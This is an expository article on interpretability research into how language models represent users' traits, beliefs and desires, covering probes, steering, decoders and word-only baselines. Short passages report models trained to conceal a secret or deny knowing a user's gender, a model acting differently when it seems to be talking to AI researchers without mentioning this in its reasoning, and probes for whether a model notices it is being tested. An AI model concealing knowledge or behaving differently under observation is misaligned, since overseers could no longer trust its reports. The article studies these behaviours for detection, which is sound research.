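# Internal representations of people, their beliefs and their desires in language models

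## What does it mean for a language model to represent a person?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. While processing text, a model computes many numbers that never appear in its output. Some of those numbers carry information about people, such as who is typing, what a character in a story believes, or what somebody is trying to get. Interpretability is the study of what these internal numbers represent.

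How a language model represents people matters in practice because an AI system meant to serve what people want has to pick out the right people and the right desires from everything it has learned from text. If a model already has a clear internal representation of what a particular person wants, engineers might be able to read that representation, check it and build on it. Whether such representations exist is an empirical question.

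### Inside the model

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every list then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network that transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list instead of overwriting it:

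list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + small network's output

This running list is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel through which all the layers exchange information. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. A conversation of a thousand tokens in a model with fifty layers therefore produces fifty thousand residual-stream activations, and a researcher has to choose which to examine. A single entry in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for weighted combinations of entries.

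A linear probe is the simplest way to find one. Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation has only three entries, (2, -1, 0.5), and that a researcher wants to tell from it whether the user is new to programming. The probe has weights (1, 0.5, 2) and a constant, the bias, of -0.5. Its score is

2 × 1 + (-1) × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 - 0.5 = 2.0

and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(-score)), turns 2.0 into a probability of about 0.88 that the user is a beginner. The weights come from training on many conversations for which the researcher already knows the answer. The real test is on conversations that the researcher held back.

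A good probe score shows that the information is present, but little more. Part of the score may reflect only what the wording already gives away, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a measured baseline for this problem. A probe can also easily detect information that the model doesn't use. *Representation in large language models*, by the philosopher Yetman (2025), makes this point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, so on Yetman's account the map represents only the streets.

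### Changing activations, and asking about them

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe finds by steering it, which means adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs and checking whether its output changes as the vector's supposed meaning predicts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built such vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, averaged the activations for that emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile"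 vector lowered it by 303. For comparison, the unsteered ratings included 583 for helping to defraud elderly people and 2465 for "be trusted with something important to someone".

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose two users ask for a dessert recipe in messages that differ only in that one mentions a nut allergy. A researcher takes an activation from the allergic user's run and puts it in the same place in the other user's run. If the other user's recipe now leaves out nuts, the copied activation carried information about the allergy and later layers used it. If the recipe stays the same, the result is less conclusive, because a model can hold the same information in several places.

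The newest tools answer questions about activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to accept activations as part of their input. A researcher inserts the activations at placeholder tokens, adds a plain question and reads the reply. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and guessing the words just before or after. The team then tested these decoders on models that concealed information. One set of models hinted at a secret word without stating it, and the decoder named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier technique that looks inside the model. Another set had learned to answer as though the user were a particular gender and to deny knowing it. The decoder also beat the earlier internal techniques on these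 models.

A decoder can give a fluent answer that does not reflect what the model represents. Barez and colleagues warn that it may reconstruct the original text from the activations and reason from that, as any reader of the text could. They report that recent studies found such failures severe and widespread. In a related design, the natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these descriptions make false claims about the input text, at a rate that does not fall with training. A decoder's report that a user wants something therefore needs the same checks as a probe's score.

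### Why predicting text would involve people

Developers do not have to build a model of people into a language model by hand. In pre-training, the first stage, the model only learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of mostly human text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that the model learns to represent people anyway. A writer forms an intention to communicate something based on their beliefs and desires, then produces words. The model is given only the words, but predicting the later ones well depends on the beliefs and desires behind the earlier ones. For example, to plausibly continue a text that sets out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to work out what else a person who believes this is likely to think, even though that belief is false and rare.

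Andreas argued from this that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of other people in it. He also argued that these representations influence what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind influences what they say.

A toy experiment illustrates the idea. Andreas invented an encyclopedia written by three types of author: A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long, without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. The propositions themselves reveal the author, so this result alone shows only that the activations contain that information.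 An intervention gave stronger evidence. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The evidence from real models was patchier. An earlier network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had developed a single unit that predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. For desires, Andreas relied on a prompting experiment in which models answered trick questions truthfully about 38% of the time by default and 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who meant to be truthful. This experiment measured behaviour and did not look for a desire in the activations. Andreas acknowledged having found only narrow slices useful for particular tasks, rather than a general representation of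 what people want.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extended the argument to chatbots. It argues that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pre-training. Post-training, the later stage in which developers reward helpful and accurate replies, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper illustrates the first stage with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation written by the pre-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, David secretly wants the same job and writes Linda a lukewarm reference. Writing this takes some grasp of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

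Marks and colleagues' evidence from inside the models is that post-trained models reuse what they learned in pre-training. For instance, one direction in activation space separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same direction exists before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. They caution that representations left over from pre-training may be easier for current tools to understand, in which case researchers will overestimate how common they are. They are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

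### Whose state of mind?

Suppose a tenant pastes a landlord's angry letter about a neighbour into a chatbot and asks for help with a reply. The model may then represent the letter's author (the landlord), a character in it (the neighbour), the user (the tenant), and the Assistant, in whose voice the model will answer. A probe that detects anger in the activations does not by itself show which of the four the model represents as angry.

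Andreas's argument applies directly to authors and characters, and it extends to users because they write their own messages. But in post-training, developers mostly reward the model for good replies, so information about the user is useful to the extent that it improves the reply. A crude picture of the user may often be enough for that.

The four can also blend together. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides whether the task is a harmless sum about dice or a script for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the user's sentence. It continued with "heads", which meant the dice sum, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the model before post-training gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds. The Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced the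 user's words, which makes it harder to infer the user's preferences from them.

### Believing and wanting

A farmer who hopes for rain tomorrow and a bride who expects it have the same proposition in mind but will act differently. Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability has to recover the attitude as well as the proposition. Most methods find concepts, so an activation that connects a user with divorce could mean that the user wants one, expects one or dreads one.

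The usual way to tell a belief from a desire is to ask what should change when it doesn't match the world. If it is dry, my belief that it is raining should change to fit the weather, whereas my desire for rain would be satisfied by a change in the weather. Andreas offers a version that suits experiments, in which a belief shares information with what an agent has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations and shares information with what the agent does. An experiment on desire therefore needs people who know the same things and act differently. A dataset in which everyone who knows about a job also wants it can't separate desire from belief.

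A model's representation of what a user wants belongs with the model's beliefs rather than its desires, because it can be true or false of the user. A model can have this representation without helping the user, just as a con artist can understand very well what a victim wants without intending to provide it.

### Tests for a handle

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a model represents a property: its activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. A representation of what a real person wants must meet more than these criteria before someone could read it and act on it with confidence. For example, if a user asks for help with a résumé and a probe indicates that they want to leave their job, meeting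 the three criteria would not be enough to justify acting confidently on that result.

Suppose a user asks for résumé advice and wants to quit their job but doesn't say so. For the model to represent this desire, a probe must be able to detect it in the model's activations, including in conversations and for users the probe wasn't trained on. The representation must also capture more than the user's wording. If the user had written "I can't wait to quit", a keyword search would have worked just as well. Finally, the model must use the representation, so if researchers steer the activations against it, the résumé advice should change to suit someone who plans to stay.

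The reading must also be accurate about the real person. A model may represent the user as looking for a new job and write the résumé accordingly, with every intervention working as predicted, when the user needs the résumé for a promotion. Only evidence from outside the model, such as the user's own answer or later actions, can show whether the reading is accurate, and even an honest answer may differ from what the user would want after thinking it over.

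The representation must also be specific to this person. Many people who ask for résumé help want to leave their jobs, so a model could be right most of the time by representing the typical person who asks. The hard case is two users with similar backgrounds and messages who want different things.

Last, the representation must persist for as long as anyone relies on it. Chalmers separates attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Ten minutes into a first conversation, a model's representation of the user is mostly in its activations, which can be fleeting. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current token and do not by themselves keep track of any one person, although the model can use attention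 to retrieve information from earlier positions. A representation used to write a résumé has to last for only one reply, but an agent that spends three months looking for vacancies for the user needs one that lasts three months or updates when the user changes their mind.

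## Do models represent who the user is?

Most research on user models has looked for traits such as age, gender and education. Users may care less about these than about getting what they want, but traits are easier to check than desires because people can report them on a survey. Work on traits produced the main methods for reading and changing a user model. It also showed that a language model can act on an incorrect representation of the user, a problem that anyone trying to read desires will face too.

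### Probes for four traits

In 2024 a Harvard University team led by Yida Chen looked for a user model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot whose weights Meta had released. Real conversations labelled with facts about the user were scarce, so the team had chatbots play users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. The categories were broad, with age, for example, divided into child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

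The team trained two kinds of linear probe. Reading probes took activations after a prompt that asked the model about the user, and by Garg's account they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Control probes took activations at the end of the user's own message, just before the model replied, without any question about the user. These were right 91% to 96% of the time, and the team used them for steering. A probe's weights can also serve as a steering vector. Adding them to the activation pushes it towards, say, "college-educated", and subtracting them pushes it away.

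The team then used the probes in a dashboard that showed ordinary users the model's current guesses about their four traits. The dashboard sat beside the chat window, and users could change a guess and see how the replies changed. People who tried it liked seeing the guesses, which helped them notice biased replies and gave them a greater sense of control.

High probe scores alone are weak evidence for a user model here, because Garg found that the role-played users' words predicted the traits about equally well. The interventions are better evidence, and a follow-up on several open-weight chatbots, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), relied on them more heavily. It measured separately how far a trait in the conversation changes the model's representation of the user and how far changing that representation changes the reply. Editing the representation while the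 models answered 120 requests had the same effects on the replies as telling the models about the user directly. When the edits gradually raised the user's represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested also shifted gradually.

Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender. The probes were trained only on conversations with invented users, yet they identified the commenter's gender 89.5% of the time, so it is unlikely that they had learned only the quirks of role-playing chatbots. The team had originally included non-binary users, but dropped the category because the generated conversations and the resulting probes conflated being non-binary with sexual orientation.

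### What the model takes to be true

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about wedding outfits and it recommends dresses, seemingly because it has taken him for a woman. A probe trained on users' actual gender should output "male" for this conversation, but we need a probe that outputs "female" to explain the recommendation.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce based their method on this distinction in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They defined a model's revealed belief by how it responds next. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, the model may give the rate for the euro. If it also answers "What is the capital?" with "Paris", it is consistently treating the user as French. To measure a revealed belief, the researchers add follow-up questions like these to a conversation and sample the model's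 replies. A second language model then judges which user trait each reply implies, and the researchers average its judgements.

They used this measure to build SynthSys, a training set covering 80 kinds of trait, from gender to how often someone exercises. Each example pairs a hidden instruction that reveals a trait with a question whose best answer depends on that trait. In one example, the instruction describes a user who "fits in exercise a few times each month", and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

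The team kept an example only if the model's reply reflected the intended trait more strongly than its reply without the instruction. The comparison matters because models have default assumptions. Llama tends to assume that users live in the United States, so a reply suited to an American doesn't show that the model used an instruction saying so. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 79,000 of 399,000 examples passed the filter.

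The researchers then trained a decoder with LatentQA, a 2024 method similar to activation oracles. The decoder learns to answer questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" with the answer that matches the revealed belief. During training it saw only activations from the user's question, so it could not read the instruction directly. A decoder can also answer questions about traits it wasn't trained on, whereas a linear probe has to be trained separately for each trait.

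The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots in which the participants also described themselves in a survey. The decoder named the user's actual gender 61% of the time, which is better than the 56% from asking Llama-3.1-8B directly but not much better than a coin toss. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders did. The decoder therefore tracked the model's assumption about the user more closely than the truth, as Choi and colleagues intended.

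The test also showed that revealed beliefs are hard to measure in real conversations, because a follow-up question can create the belief it is supposed to detect. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and one for the user's obituary, and kept only conversations in which the two agreed. These requests worked only for gender and only in the 8-billion-parameter model, so for the other traits, and for the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared the decoder with the survey answers instead.

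When asked directly, the larger model named the user's gender correctly 26% of the time if it could answer freely and 6% if it had to choose from a list. Its decoder was correct 47% of the time. The researchers suggest that asking models directly may become less reliable as they become more capable. Gender is also a sensitive subject, and a model that avoids stating a guess about it can still act on that guess.

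### Why reading was easier than steering

Choi and colleagues also used the decoder to steer the model. They wrote questions and answers describing a different user, for example one who lives in Lebanon instead of Switzerland. They then adjusted the model's activations in twenty small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give the new answers. They put the adjusted activations back into the model and checked whether its replies suited someone in Lebanon.

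A decoder that read the residual stream at one middle layer was about as good at reading traits as one that read it at every layer, but only the all-layer decoder steered the model well. Adjustments made with the single-layer decoder changed that decoder's answer but changed the model's replies much less.

Choi and colleagues report this difference without explaining it. One likely reason is that the model represents a trait in many places, and reading the trait only requires finding it in one of them. While writing a reply, the model uses attention at every layer to retrieve information from the user's message. An edit at layer 15 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the original trait can still reach the reply through them.

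This is probably not the whole explanation. Another decoder read from every layer but used the keys and values, which attention computes from the residual stream. It read traits well but still failed to steer the model. The small steps may sometimes find a change that affects the decoder's answer but has little effect on the model.

Interventions that didn't involve the decoder help separate these problems. The team searched the model for individual neurons that led it to treat a user as being from a particular country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Turning these neurons up changed the model's assumption about the user, and the decoder's answer changed with it. The single-layer decoder tracked these changes as well as the all-layer one did, so it could detect an effective edit even though it was poor at finding one.

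### User models in larger systems

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Transluce's next decoder, described in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, to predict a model's behaviour. It had more limited access to the model's activations, which were first reduced to a short list of learned concepts that its answers have to rest on.

Anthropic researchers have since used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to find user traits in much larger models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the descriptions mention traits such as gender and occupation when someone could infer them from the context.

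An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly suggested that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions pointed to the language well before the model used it.

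This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data for a cause. They found examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Such examples would reward a model for guessing an English writer's "real" language from tiny cues. Because the descriptions can invent details, these examples are important corroboration. The case also shows that a user model can be persistent and influential with almost no basis in what the user wrote.

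Models can recognise particular people as well as traits. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names and email addresses of 280 people, some of them well-known AI researchers. When the user appeared to be one of these researchers, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do, and the effect was far larger for a few individuals. Claude mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in under 1% of the transcripts they checked. This evidence comes from behaviour alone, and it concerns people the model had probably read a lot about in training, unlike most users.

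### A vector for reading and writing

The Transluce decoder could read a user model but could not always change it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one representation for both reading and changing the user model. Their method uses two copies of the same language model, a teacher and a student, and leaves the weights of both unchanged.

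First, the researchers show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions cover 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI. The probabilities the model assigns to the options, such as 70% for "male" and 30% for "female", become the target.

The student then has to reproduce these probabilities without seeing the conversation. The teacher reads the conversation, and a trained table of numbers called the read map, A, compresses its activation at one layer, h, into a user vector, v, of only 128 numbers. For the models in the study this is a 32-fold compression. A second trained table, the write map B, expands the vector and adds it to the student's activation at the same layer:

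v = A × h(teacher)

new h(student) = h(student) + B × v

The student sees only the question and this addition, so everything it knows about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

Training adjusts A and B to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities q are from the target probabilities p:

KL divergence = sum over the options of p × ln(p/q)

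The divergence is zero when the student's probabilities match the target's. If the target is 70% male and 30% female and the student outputs 50% for each, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. If the student outputs 10% male and 90% female, it rises to about 1.03.

The user vector kept most of the information that linear probes could find in the full activation. To steer with it, Holmov and colleagues averaged the vectors for conversations in which the model took the user to be male, for example, and did the same for female. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations through B. On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering, which takes the difference between average activations directly, and 13% for a random vector.

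The learned write map accounts for much of this. When the team kept the user vector and replaced B with a random map, steering worked less well for 85 of the 86 changes they tried on Llama. An edit at one layer can therefore work well if training has found an effective way to make it. The advantage was smaller in the other two models:

| Model | Steering through the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
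| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Results also varied by attribute. All three models' beliefs about whether the user trusts AI were among the easiest to change, but steering changed Qwen's answer about the user's continent only 18% of the time.

Editing one attribute in Llama also changed the model's answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. These unintended changes were more frequent than the intended changes from ordinary steering. An engineer who used this vector to correct the model's representation of a user's income could easily change its representation of the user's education or mood as well.

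Another reason for caution about the 78% is that Holmov and colleagues trained the vector to reproduce answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, then scored the steering with questions of the same kind. Transluce's revealed beliefs, by contrast, came from ordinary requests in which the model had to act on its assumption. For open-ended replies, Holmov and colleagues offer examples, such as a story whose main character changes gender. Their one systematic result on behaviour is that changing a model's assumption about a user's intentions affects how often it refuses harmful requests.

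Different organisations trained the three models, but in each one most of the user vector was the same for every user. Probes on this shared part classified the default user as male, European, middle-income and well-intentioned, with high confidence only for "well-intentioned".

The researchers compared the rest using centred kernel alignment, a score that is near 1 when two models place the same conversations in a similar arrangement and near 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. The three pairs of models averaged 0.75. The researchers then rotated one model's vectors to line up with another's. On conversations where the two models disagreed, the receiving model's probe then gave the other model's answer 53% to 54% of the time, against 30% for a random rotation. Some of this similarity could come from the method, since all three vectors were trained on the same conversations and the same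 13 questions. Still, the result suggests a tool for reading one model's representation of the user might need only modest changes to work on another.

### Invented users and real ones

In many studies of user models, the researchers write the user's trait into the conversation. Holmov and colleagues tested whether this matters by writing 15,000 prompts that declare something about the user before an unrelated task. One begins "Hi! I don't have much money", followed by a question about why people have to file tax returns. They trained linear probes on Llama's activations for these prompts and scored the probes by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

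The probes trained on declarations of a user's traits scored 0.99 on new declarations but 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred much better, scoring 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on declarations. A probe that is nearly perfect on declared traits may therefore have learned to detect the declaration rather than the trait.

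Part of the drop may come from a change in what counted as the right answer. In the invented prompts it was the trait the researchers had declared, but in the natural conversations it was whatever the model chose in the multiple-choice questions. The conversations were also only loosely "natural", since more than half of the texts used to train the user vectors were prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a chatbot.

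Work on ordinary conversations has found similar results. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on two large collections of real chats, including PRISM, and tested them on people not in the training data. The probes generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, but even the best had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.4 when choosing among all the categories of a trait, and about 0.7 when choosing between two equally common ones. The researchers also asked a frontier model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven traits from PRISM conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of the traits, gender and English proficiency.

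These low scores show that the near-perfect scores on role-played users are a poor guide to what a model represents about a real person after one conversation. They do not prove that the models lack a user model, since a conversation about credit-card debt, for example, may contain too little evidence of the user's religion for any reader to infer it.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then examined what made the models' advice differ between users. They added questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of each conversation. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but the largest significant difference between demographic groups was about $571. The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor. Models recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about job hunting.

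Comparing pairs of users separates the effect of demographic group from the effect of conversation topic. Gemma 3 12B recommended salaries that differed by an average of $1,494 when two users from the same group had discussed the same topic, and by $1,678 when they had discussed different topics. For users from different groups, the differences were almost identical, at $1,508 and $1,681.

Topic associations make revealed beliefs harder to measure. A model that recommends a low salary after a conversation about job hunting may have inferred that the user is poor or young, or it may have carried over an association with the topic without representing anything about the user.

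## How much of a probe's success comes from the words alone?

Suppose someone tells a chatbot "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" and a probe on the model's activations classifies the user as wealthy. The model may have inferred from the car that the user probably has money, or its activations may only encode the word "Rolls-Royce", which the probe has learned to associate with wealth. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, a talk on the Harvard user probes they had helped build, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) asked whether such a probe reveals "a world model or a word model".

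Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether a probe for the user's wealth relies on words alone by changing who owns the car. One set of prompts said "I have a Kia car", then replaced Kia with more expensive brands up to Rolls-Royce. The other set said "George told me his friend has" the same cars. A method that only adds up points for words would give "Rolls-Royce" the same number of points in both sets. If the probe tracks the user's wealth, the brand should matter far more in the first set. They took the results as support for a user model, although the test covered one trait and a few sentence templates.

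Other results look more like word counting. *What gives you away*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, rebuilt the Harvard probes on a small Llama model and measured how they responded to 520 single edits to users' messages. Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Given a neutral question, the probe assigned a 94% probability that the user was male. Adding "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, and "as a mum of three" lowered it only to about 50%. The two phrases shifted the probe's score equally far in opposite directions before it was converted to a probability. A person who read "as a mum of three" would be nearly certain that the user was a woman, whatever they had assumed before.

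### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes a way to measure how much of a probe's score the words explain. The floor is the score that simple features of the text already achieve, without any language model. The ceiling is the best score that the full text allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

share recovered = (probe - floor) / (ceiling - floor)

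One of Garg's examples uses probes that Gurnee and Tegmark trained to predict where a place is from Llama-2's activations as it processes the place's name. The score is R², the fraction of the variation in location that the predictions account for. The probe on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world. But spelling gives clues to location (names ending in "-shire" are often in England), and a predictor that used only short sequences of letters scored 0.61. With the ceiling set at 1, the share recovered is

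(0.91 - 0.61) / (1 - 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77

The activations therefore contain most of what spelling leaves unexplained. For places within New York City, the same model's probe scored 0.36, which was within the margin of error of the spelling floor, 0.33. Many of these names contain a borough or a street number, so the probe's score is not good evidence that the model has a map of the city.

Interpreting a probe's score requires knowing the best possible score as much as the score achievable from the words alone. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on data in which the individual studies were noisier. The probe's score for a quantity the model needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information, not because the representation had deteriorated. The best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47,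 and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%.

Probes may also have done so poorly on the real chats that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied because the chats contained little evidence of the users' traits. Even a frontier model could infer few of the traits from them.

Garg's shares are approximate when the ceiling is unknown. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes a positive share look smaller than it is, while a weak text classifier makes the floor too low and the share too large. The choice of the classifier's features also needs care, because the text is a language model's only source of information about a user. A powerful enough classifier would raise the floor to the ceiling, and no probe could exceed it. The floor measures how well a particular kind of shallow reading does.

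### The user probes reconsidered

Role-played conversations have plenty of information about the user, but most of it is on the surface. Garg took the 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait that the Harvard team had released and trained a classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences. It did about as well as the probes:

| Trait | Words alone (floor) | Reading probe | Control probe |
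| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

All four reading probes score within the floor's margin of error, and all four control probes score below the floor. The headroom is only 2 to 8 percentage points, so the share of it that each probe recovers is too unstable to be useful. For example, the reading probe's two-point lead on gender amounts to fewer than twenty conversations in the test set.

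Garg found that a classifier given only the role-played users' messages did as well as one given the whole conversation, so the clues were in those messages. Some of the clues were habits of the chatbot playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones generated by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status.

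As Garg acknowledges, this doesn't show that Llama lacks a user model. The role-played messages were designed to reveal each trait, so a model that understood the user very well and a model that only kept track of words could both produce these scores.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) suggests that the model computes the user's trait instead of just passing the words along, because the probes became more accurate at deeper layers. But accuracy could also rise with depth because more of the user's words have reached the single position the probes read. Attention takes several layers to bring information there from the rest of the conversation.

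Chen and colleagues' test on real Reddit commenters is better evidence, but they gave no words-only baseline for it. A fair baseline would be a word classifier trained on the same invented conversations and tested on the same Reddit comments.

### Random labels

A different problem is that a probe can learn a task by itself, and an older check tests for this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

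A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the more complex one. The more complex probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its success was weak evidence about ELMo.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that this control is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured how compactly one can transmit the correct labels to someone who has the activations.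 This measure penalises a probe that needs a lot of effort to reach its score.

Neither approach would have revealed the problem with the user probes. If a role-played user writes "my grandchildren visited", even a very simple probe can learn that the user is old. Assigning random ages to the conversations would remove the link between grandchildren and age, so the probe would do badly on those labels. Its selectivity would therefore be high, even though it could infer the user's real age from the words alone.

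Random labels can be more revealing when researchers build a direction from one set of texts and score it on another. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. The usual method averages the activations for prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average for ordinary prompts, and checks whether the resulting direction separates a new set of test questions from real user requests. Noël randomly swapped the two sides of the example pairs, which made the direction meaningless, but it still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The new test questions were multiple-choice and the user requests were not, so they were easy to separate by format, and word counts alone did so almost perfectly.

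### Changing the wording

Noël also varied the sentences announcing a test while keeping the task the same. Directions built from the same announcement but different tasks had a cosine similarity above 0.999 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.37 for directions built from different announcements. Collecting more tasks would not have helped, because most of the variation came from how each model responded to each announcement. On a generous assumption about how much models really differ, Noël estimates that comparing them reliably takes about nine announcements, but published studies used one.

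The same problem applies to people's desires. If a researcher finds a direction for "wants to leave their job" using messages from a thousand users who all write "I'm fed up with my boss", the direction may represent being fed up with a boss rather than wanting to leave.

One remedy is to end every conversation with the same message and probe only there. The final words then can't reveal the answer, so any information about it must have come from earlier in the conversation. But attention may only have copied a telltale word forward. Testing the probe on phrasings absent from its training helps guard against this. Kwon (2026) used both methods in *They Infer What You Meant*, a study of what users want from a reply, and a word classifier's accuracy dropped to 48%, about the same as guessing.

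Kwon's study also makes the argument from depth more convincing, because it includes a comparison case in which accuracy does not improve with depth. When Kwon deliberately let the wording give the answer away, the probe was already perfect at layer 6. When the wording no longer gave the answer away, the probe scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24.

Testing a probe on statements about a different subject is harder. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and some of their statements compared two numbers. Garg found that a classifier using only the wording could predict the truth of those statements 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe's success on them showed very little. But probes trained on the number comparisons were also 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where Garg's word classifier was 49% accurate.

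Success on new wording still doesn't prove that a probe has found the intended property. A word counter treats "broke" and "skint" as unrelated, but a language model gives synonyms similar activations, so a probe could recognise an unfamiliar phrase even if the model doesn't represent the user's finances. The phrasings may also share some other property. For example, people who want to leave their jobs tend to sound unhappy, so a probe that detects unhappiness would also do well on new phrasings. To separate the two, researchers need examples such as a cheerful person who wants to leave and an unhappy one who wants to stay.

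### The limits of steering

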